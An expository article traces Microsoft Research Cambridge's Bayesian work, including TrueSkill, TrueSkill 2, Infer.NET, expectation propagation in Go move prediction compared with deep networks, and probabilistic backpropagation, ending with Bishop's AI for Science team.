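A second test counted draws, which should be most common in games that a system rates as close. TrueSkill did better than Elo in free-for-all and head-to-head games but worse in small-team games. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that summing individual performances may be the wrong way to model a team's performance in these games, since most of them were capture-the-flag.

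Two of the highest-rated free-for-all players reached stable TrueSkill ratings after about ten games, compared with a theoretical minimum that averages about five. Elo took much longer. Two players are too few to test the method, but ratings certainly take longer to stabilize in team games, where a win or a loss provides at most one bit of information about all the players combined. Microsoft Research puts the minimum at 3 games per player for an eight-player free-for-all and 91 for two teams of eight, and says it can take up to three times as many in practice.

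Once the system was running on Xbox Live, Herbrich and colleagues found that players treated the displayed rating as a reward or a punishment. Some stopped playing to protect it, while others chose their opponents carefully or cheated. The model does not account for such behaviour because it assumes that results reflect skill. Microsoft tried to prevent some of it with rules. For example, two friends in one party could not join opposing teams, since one might lose on purpose to raise the other's rating.

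### TrueSkill 2

The original TrueSkill considers only who took part in a game and the final order. Some players complained that they had outscored everyone and still gained nothing because their team lost. Microsoft's answer, still on its TrueSkill page, was that players would exploit any individual statistic. For example, some would kill a teammate to get the flag if carrying it counted.

Minka, Cleven and Zaykov (2018) took the opposite course in *TrueSkill 2* and added information about individual players to the model: kills, experience, squad membership, tendency to quit, and skill in other modes of the same game. *TrueSkill 2* reports that, on past matches of *Halo 5*, the new version predicted 68% of results correctly, compared with 52% for the original. Accuracy near 50% can be a sign of good matchmaking, but the 68% shows that many of these matches were uneven and that the original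 had missed information available before they began.

gamer_152, in *TrueSkill*, a detailed post on the gaming site Giant Bomb, describes the effect of kill rates. Differences in kills per minute went with differences of up to 13% in how often players won, where the original model expected about 2%. The post also relays a report from Josh Menke, the designer responsible for matchmaking at the game's developer. After the April 2018 launch in *Halo 5*'s social and Warzone modes, the bottom tenth of players won about 50% of their games, up from 37%. This is a better guide to fairness than accuracy on past matches, although it comes second-hand. Neither figure settles the older worry that players will chase kills once kills count.

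### From VIBES to Infer.NET

Deriving TrueSkill's update equations took expert work, as it did for other models. Bishop, Spiegelhalter and Winn wrote in *VIBES* that deriving and programming the updates for each new application of variational Bayes was time-consuming and error-prone. The VIBES program, which let users draw a model on screen, did both automatically.

It ran on an algorithm from Winn's doctorate, which Winn and Bishop (2005), in *Variational Message Passing*, set out in full. Suppose that the approximation q treats the unknowns as independent. With the other parts of q held fixed, the best distribution for the unknown xⱼ satisfies

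ln qⱼ(xⱼ) = average of ln p(x, D) over the other unknowns + constant

The joint distribution p(x, D) is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and only the terms that involve xⱼ affect its update. Each neighbour in the graph can therefore send a short message containing the averages used in that update. Every update raises the lower bound on the log evidence, unless the bound is already at a local maximum, so users can check for convergence by tracking the bound. The basic method requires each unknown to keep the same type of distribution after an update, but Winn and Bishop extended it to some other models by adding parameters.

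Variational message passing would not have been enough for TrueSkill, because the factor for a win is zero when d is negative. The method's Gaussian approximation fails here for the same reason as on the Bayes point machine, so a general tool needed EP as well.

Infer.NET, which the Cambridge team began in 2004, offers EP, variational message passing and Gibbs sampling. Winn (2008), in *Infer.NET and CSOFT*, presented it with a language that adds three operations to C#, for declaring a random quantity, stating a fact about it, and inferring its posterior. For example, a program that picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random and tests whether its square is greater than 50 returns a probability of 0.3. TrueSkill without draws takes about ten lines in this language.

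The first version of Infer.NET built a factor graph in memory and moved around it during inference, which was slow and made the code hard to maintain. The second version is a compiler. It transforms the model in steps, setting up a channel for each link in the graph, replacing the channels with message calculations, and putting those calculations in a workable order. The output is a C# program that runs inference for that model. Each intermediate stage is also valid C#, so a programmer can read it.

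### Model-based machine learning and its costs

Winn illustrated the advantage with a joke model of a boss who approves travel requests. The boss is usually in a good mood after coffee or if it isn't raining, and a good mood raises the chance of approval from 40% to 90%. On a rainy day, with a 60% chance of coffee, the chance of approval is 71%. A hand-written program for this takes a page of code and computes only that probability. If the boss has just approved one trip and a friend asks for another, the program needs a new derivation to find the friend's chance of approval, but the inference engine returns 79% after one more variable is added to the model.

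Larger changes work the same way. Winn's *Extensions to the core model* takes TrueSkill from two players to many players and then to teams by changing one assumption at a time and running EP on each new graph. For a race in which only a team's fastest member counts, one would replace the sum of the members' performances with their maximum. Microsoft Research's announcement, *The Microsoft Infer.NET machine learning framework goes open source*, adds that people who design their own model can understand why the system makes a particular prediction.

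This works only if somebody can supply a good model, and TrueSkill's history shows how difficult that is. Its designers were experts with plenty of data, yet they first assumed that players' skills stayed fixed, modelled a team's performance as the sum of its players' performances, which may not suit capture-the-flag, and for more than a decade left out information that could have corrected many of the predictions. Explicit assumptions made these faults easier to repair, but it took complaints from players and comparisons with real results to find them.

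The other drawback is that automatic inference hides the approximation from the user. Infer.NET returns a mean and a variance even when the posterior is far from Gaussian, and switching from EP to variational message passing may give a much narrower answer for the same model, as on the clutter problem. Neither method provides an estimate of its own error, so a user who needs reliable uncertainties has to check them another way, such as by running a sampler on a small version of the problem.

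### Science and advertising

Microsoft released Infer.NET for academic use in 2008, and researchers have since used it in hundreds of papers. The project's bibliography, *Papers using Infer.NET*, includes work on forests, crowdsourcing, student exams and the immune system. One medical study, *Beyond Atopy* (2010), by Angela Simpson, Winn, Bishop and others, examined allergies and asthma in a group of children followed from birth. Doctors had commonly used a single label, atopy, for a tendency to allergic reactions, but the study found multiple patterns of sensitization and related them to asthma. A 2013 paper from an overlapping team reported similar findings in two such groups of children.

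TrueSkill's mathematics was also used in advertising. In 2010 Graepel, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Thomas Borchert and Herbrich published a system for predicting whether users of Microsoft's Bing search engine would click on an advertisement. The system keeps a Gaussian distribution over the weight of each feature of the advertisement and the search. It adds up the weights that apply, much as TrueSkill adds up the skills of a team's members, and treats a click as a win. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) lists click prediction among the uses of TrueSkill, along with sports, education and recommender systems.

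### What is still in use

By 2018 Infer.NET was running inside Office, Xbox and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. TrueSkill 2 used it to update players' skill ratings after each round, which took about a millisecond. That October, Microsoft made the library open source under a licence that permits commercial use. Development has continued slowly. NuGet's *Microsoft.ML.Probabilistic.Compiler 0.4.2504.701* lists nine releases of the compiler since then, and as of August 2026 the newest was from 7 April 2025. Programmers were still changing the source code on 8 December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *dotnet/infer*.

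TrueSkill 2 has largely replaced the original in Microsoft's own games. It started in *Gears of War 4* and spread to *Halo 5*, *Gears 5*, *Halo Infinite* and *Forza Motorsport*, according to Microsoft's TrueSkill page, last revised in June 2024. Outside games, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the original algorithm for rating AI models, because a large standard deviation shows which models need more testing.

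## How the Bayesian approach compared with deep learning and combined with it

Two groups of researchers, one in 2006 and the other in 2014, built programs to predict an expert's next move in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. The 2006 program was Bayesian, and two of its three authors worked at the Cambridge laboratory. It predicted the expert's move in 34% of test positions. The 2014 program, a deep neural network, reached 55%.

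### Ranking patterns of stones

In *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2006), Stern, Herbrich and Graepel valued each possible move by the stones around it. They defined 14 regions of increasing size centred on the move, the largest covering the whole board, and collected the patterns of stones in these regions from 181,000 professional games. They found roughly 600 million patterns and kept the 12 million that had occurred at least twice around an expert's move. Each pattern also included eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the move saved stones from immediate capture. In a new position, their program matched each legal move to the largest stored pattern that fit.

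The model that ranks these patterns closely resembles TrueSkill, with patterns in place of players. Each position is a contest among all legal moves, and the expert's move is the winner. As in TrueSkill, EP computes the updates within a contest, and assumed-density filtering carries the results from one contest to the next.

On 4,400 new games, the program ranked the expert's move first 34% of the time and in its top ten 76% of the time. It did best in the opening, where it often recognized the whole board. Later in the game only small patterns matched, and the program had no way to tell whether a group of stones could be captured. Players who tried it put its strength at 10 to 15 kyu, a beginner's grade.

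Stern and colleagues also tried a much simpler model that counted how often experts chose a pattern when it was available. To their surprise, it predicted moves about as well as the ranking model. Counting should fail when the evidence forms a chain. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to D, then B and C each win one comparison out of two, so counting scores them equally even though the ranking model can place B above C. Such chains are rare in Go. Standard opening moves are usually played as soon as they become available, and in the endgame most of the competing moves are available at the same time, so the data include direct comparisons between them.

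The ranking model gave clearly better probabilities. Its log evidence over 750 test games was −450,000, compared with −630,000 for counting. At about 250 moves a game, this means the ranking model typically gave the expert's move a probability of 9%, compared with 3.5% for the counting model. Part of the difference arises because the counting model doesn't account for the rule that a player makes exactly one move, so it assigns some probability to impossible outcomes.

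### A network with twelve layers

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a convolutional network instead of collecting patterns. The network passes small grids of weights, called filters, over the board and computes a weighted sum at every point. It sets negative sums to zero and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own filters. Each layer can therefore respond to larger arrangements of stones than the one before. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 361 points. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the experts' moves more probable, and ends with a single value for each weight.

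The network had 2.3 million weights and was trained on 50 graphics processors, using 27.4 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. Its input included the stones, how recently each had been played, the number of empty points next to them, and the player's rank. It predicted 55.2% of moves, and the move played was among its top ten choices 94% of the time. One of the researchers, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, predicted 52% (±5.8 points) on a sample of the same positions. Stern and colleagues had described their 34% as comparable with strong human play. That now looks too generous, although their test positions came from different games.

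### What explains the gap

The test games, input features and computing power all changed between the two experiments, so the 21-point difference does not measure the effect of Bayesian inference. The amount of data did not change much, since Maddison and colleagues used about 160,000 games. Several other results help to separate the causes.

Keeping a distribution over ratings, as EP does, made little difference to accuracy in predicting Go moves. *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) reached 34.9% with only 652 games by treating a move as a team of features whose ratings add up. Its method finds only the single most likely rating for each feature, although Coulom called it Bayesian. *Comparison of Bayesian Move Prediction Systems for Computer Go* (Wistuba, Schaefers and Platzner, 2012) extended the EP model to handle teams and tested both methods with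 the same games and features. With 10,000 training games, EP predicted 37.35% of moves and Coulom's method 37.86%. With 20,000 games, EP reached 38.04% because it could process one position at a time, while Coulom's method ran out of memory. Simple counting predicted only 30.17% with 10,000 games, so its good result in 2006 did not carry over to teams of features.

Going from 5,000 games to 20,000 improved the EP model by only 1.7 points, so more data would not have closed the gap either. Switching to a neural network was not enough by itself, since one with a single small hidden layer had scored 34.6% in 2008. The large improvement came with larger, deeper networks, as Maddison and colleagues found when they trained networks of different sizes on the same data. The last column gives the share of games each network won against GnuGo, an older Go program, when it chose moves without looking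 ahead.

| Network | Moves predicted | Wins against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Built-in knowledge also helped larger networks less. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and Stern and colleagues built this symmetry into their patterns. Forcing a three-layer network's filters to respect the symmetry raised accuracy from 43.3% to 44.3%. In a six-layer network it made no useful difference; accuracy was 49.6% without the constraint and 49.4% with it.

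The usual Bayesian warning about overfitting did not apply to the ten-layer network, which scored 55% on its training positions and 54.5% on new ones. The network also had far fewer adjustable numbers than the Bayesian program, which stored a mean and a variance for each of 12 million patterns.

### Graepel and AlphaGo

Graepel worked on both approaches. After moving to DeepMind, he helped design the search in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. It won all five games of a formal match against the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites the Cambridge paper among the earlier work on predicting moves that it built on. It also lists Graepel among the people who managed and advised the project and those who wrote the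 paper.

AlphaGo's 13-layer network predicted 57.0% of expert moves when its input included hand-chosen features and 55.7% when its input was just the board and the history of moves, so the features added little. The search used the network's probabilities to decide which moves to explore first, as Stern and colleagues had suggested for their own system. AlphaGo still used pattern matching where speed mattered. To play out thousands of quick games to the end, it used a linear model of small patterns that was right only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, against 3 milliseconds for the network.

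Overfitting did become a problem in another part of AlphaGo, the network that estimates who will win. Positions from one game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorized results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. A Bayesian would average over the possible weights, but Silver and colleagues instead had the program play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This solution works only when a computer can generate enough training data, which it can't do for a medical study, for example.

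### The case for each approach

The strongest argument for deep learning is that a large enough network learned a function that reliably judged moves in Go from little more than the rules and examples, after many researchers had concluded that nobody could write down or learn one. Bishop now gives a similar account of the history of neural networks. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, he recalls that early networks relied on features that experts designed by hand, and did only "the last little bit of work" themselves. Larger networks and data sets let researchers remove much of that expert knowledge. He adds that some assumptions always remain, because nothing can learn from data without them.

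*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) acknowledges deep learning's successes but describes two problems with ordinary training. Someone has to tune settings such as the learning rate, often by training the network many times. Training also produces only a point estimate of each weight, so predictions ignore any uncertainty about the weights. The Go network's output probabilities can show that several moves are plausible, but not whether the position resembles anything in the training data.

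Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both approaches, either by using learned predictors to speed up Bayesian inference or by applying Bayesian inference to a neural network's weights.

### Learning to send EP's messages

EP needs a way to match moments for each type of factor in a model. There is a formula for a Gaussian or a TrueSkill win, but an expert may have to work out an approximation by hand for an unusual factor. This limited which factors users of a general tool such as Infer.NET could include in their models. In 2013, Heess, Tarlow and Winn asked in *Learning to Pass Expectation Propagation Messages* whether a neural network or similar predictor could learn these calculations. Tarlow and Winn were at Microsoft Research, and Heess was at University College London.

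The training data come from a slow but general method, importance sampling. *Passing Expectation Propagation Messages with Kernel Methods* (2015) describes the procedure, which it shares with the 2013 work:

1. Generate many sets of incoming messages of the kind the factor is likely to receive.
2. For each set, estimate the moments of the combined distribution by sampling.
3. Train a predictor to go from the incoming messages to those moments.
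4. During inference, use the predictor's answer in place of sampling, and divide out the incoming message as EP normally does.

The sampling then happens only once, in advance. The first step is the weak point, because someone has to guess which messages will occur, and a predictor can be badly wrong about messages unlike those it was trained on.

The next year Eslami, Tarlow and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, moved the learning into inference itself in *Just-In-Time Learning for Fast and Flexible Inference*. They reasoned that any one application needs only a small fraction of the calculations a model could require, so a program can learn those as they come up. *Kernel-Based Just-In-Time Learning for Passing Expectation Propagation Messages* (2015) develops the idea with a predictor that estimates its own uncertainty and updates itself as the incoming messages change. The experiments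 include logistic regression, a standard classifier, on four real data sets. In this work the learned part is small and a person still writes the overall model, so its assumptions can still be inspected.

### Probabilistic backpropagation

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Researchers had used Laplace's method, sampling, variational Bayes and EP to train such networks, but most of these were too slow for large data sets. Hernández-Lobato and Adams, then at Harvard, designed a faster method based on assumed-density filtering. They gave each weight its own Gaussian, with mean m and variance v.

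Ordinary training, or backpropagation, runs an input forward through the network to get a prediction, then works backwards to find how each weight affected the error. Probabilistic backpropagation does the same with means and variances. Suppose that a unit receives n inputs, where input i has mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ and its weight has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ. The unit adds up the products of weights and inputs and divides by √n. The total, a, has

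mean of a = Σ mᵢμᵢ / √n

variance of a = Σ (mᵢ²sᵢ + vᵢμᵢ² + vᵢsᵢ) / n

The three terms of the variance come from uncertainty about the input, uncertainty about the weight, and the two together. With many inputs, their weighted sum is roughly Gaussian, so the method treats it as exactly Gaussian.

The unit then replaces negative totals with zero. This turns the Gaussian into a spike at zero plus the positive part of the curve, much like the cut that a win makes in TrueSkill. Formulas give the mean and variance of this shape. For example, a total with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method passes a Gaussian with the new mean and variance to the next layer, and continues until it has a mean and variance for the network's prediction. Adding the noise variance to the prediction's variance gives a Gaussian whose probability density at the observed answer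 is Z.

The backward pass finds how log Z changes with each m and v, and updates them with two formulas from Minka's thesis:

new m = m + v (∂ log Z / ∂m)

new v = v − v² [(∂ log Z / ∂m)² − 2 (∂ log Z / ∂v)]

If Z were exact, the updated mean and variance would match those of the true posterior for that weight. For example, a network might have one weight with mean 0 and variance 1, an input of 1, and noise of variance 1. If the observed answer is 2, the derivatives of log Z with respect to the weight's mean and variance are 1 and 0.25. The new mean is then 1 and the new variance 0.5, the same values Bayes' rule gives. The variance also acts as a learning rate, so uncertain weights change more than well-determined ones, just as the ratings of uncertain players change more in TrueSkill.

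Full EP would need to store an approximate factor for every data point, or roughly 8.5 billion numbers for the largest data set in the experiments and a network of about 9,200 weights. Hernández-Lobato and Adams instead go through the data repeatedly without removing the old factors, and use full EP only for the prior. Each pass after the first therefore counts the same data as if they were new, and too many passes make the variances too small.

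They compared probabilistic backpropagation with ordinary backpropagation and a form of variational Bayes on ten regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units and 40 passes through the data. Probabilistic backpropagation had the lowest error on six data sets and ordinary backpropagation on the other four. Variational Bayes did poorly, which they attributed to noise from its sampling. The table shows results for four of the ten data sets.

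| Data set | Data points | Error, ordinary | Error, probabilistic | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 506 | 3.228 | 3.014 | 677 | 13 |
| Energy Efficiency | 768 | 1.098 | 1.804 | 675 | 19 |
| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 4.539 | 4.732 | 4,831 | 485 |
| Year Prediction | 515,345 | 8.932 | 8.879 | 65,131 | 6,119 |

Ordinary backpropagation looks slow because its time includes trying 30 different settings, which the probabilistic version does not need. On the largest data set, one ordinary run would have taken around 2,000 seconds, about a third of the time of the probabilistic one. The probabilistic version therefore saves time only for someone who would otherwise have to search for good settings.

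A better test of the uncertainty estimates was to use them to choose data. Starting from 20 examples, the program added nine more, each time picking the one with the most uncertain prediction. On the Boston data, the error was 5.48 with the chosen examples and 6.72 with nine random ones. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler used as the standard of accuracy, the errors were 5.16 and 5.75. Choosing examples clearly helped both methods on the same four of nine data sets, though the probabilistic method's errors stayed higher than the sampler's.

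These networks were tiny compared with the ones that had succeeded at Go. Minka's reading list, *A roadmap to research on EP*, includes the method among uses of EP for neural networks and has no later entry on that subject. The main objection to going further is the memory and computing time required. Keeping a variance for every weight doubles the numbers to store, and the largest language models have around a trillion weights. Sampling is even more demanding. Hernández-Lobato and Adams drew 30,000 samples of the weights for a demonstration with just 20 data points. The Go results may help explain why many researchers would rather use the same memory and computing time for a bigger ordinary network.

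### Bishop's return to neural networks

Bishop's three textbooks reflect the changes in the field. *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* came out in 1995, and the Bayesian textbook in 2006. *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*, which he wrote with his son Hugh, was Springer Nature's best-selling book in both 2024 and 2025, according to Microsoft Research.

Bishop's third book began as an update of his second during the 2020 pandemic lockdown, when his son Hugh had just finished a computer science degree. The second book, published in 2006, was still widely used but predated the rise of deep learning. Bishop and Hugh soon decided to write a new book instead of adding chapters. They put it aside when Hugh joined the self-driving company Wayve and Bishop started a new team, then returned to it after ChatGPT made the subject famous. Bishop divides the field's history into three eras.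 The first was neural networks, and the second was a broad period of graphical models, support vector machines and other methods, which includes the laboratory's best-known Bayesian work. The third is the current era of deep networks.

Bishop continued to use probability, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, praised his new book for its "solid anchoring in probability". In Bishop's account, a language model that predicts the next word is learning the probability distribution that its training text came from. But that is a distribution over words, while his 2008 argument against point estimates centered on a distribution over weights.

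### From the Cambridge laboratory to AI for Science

Bishop founded Microsoft Research's AI for Science team in 2022 because he thought deep learning was especially relevant to scientific discovery. At a conference in December 2024, he told Microsoft Research that his career had come full circle. His last project in nuclear fusion had been to control the hot gas in a reactor in real time. Solving the equation governing the gas took about a million times too long, so he and his colleagues solved it many times in advance and trained a two-layer network on the answers. The new team uses the same strategy with much larger networks. Bishop says these networks usually run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the simulations they learn from. That figure leaves out the time needed to produce the training data, so the method saves time overall when scientists need many predictions.

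One project looks for drugs against tuberculosis. A language model trained on written formulas for molecules proposes candidates, using information about the shape of the protein that the drug should attach to. A variational autoencoder supplies information about a molecule that already works so that the model can improve on it. This kind of network derives from variational Bayes. It learns to compute an approximate posterior for each example, and its training raises a lower bound on the log evidence. According to Bishop, the best new molecule bound more than 100 times as strongly as the team's starting molecule in laboratory tests. It still faces many steps, including clinical trials. The team has also built Aurora, a weather model that it adapted to forecast air pollution, for which there are far fewer measurements.

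Scientific work has also revived some of the reasoning of the Bayesian years. Data from experiments and simulations are often scarce, and Bishop compares the situation to machine learning 10 or 20 years earlier. The team builds assumptions from physics into its networks that hold almost exactly, such as that rotating a molecule in empty space does not change its energy. In Go, a similar assumption stopped helping once the network was large, but Go had millions of training positions.

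AI for Science is a global team, and it has not replaced the older research at Cambridge. Minka was still looking for practical ways to approximate a posterior in his 2026 work on sampling.
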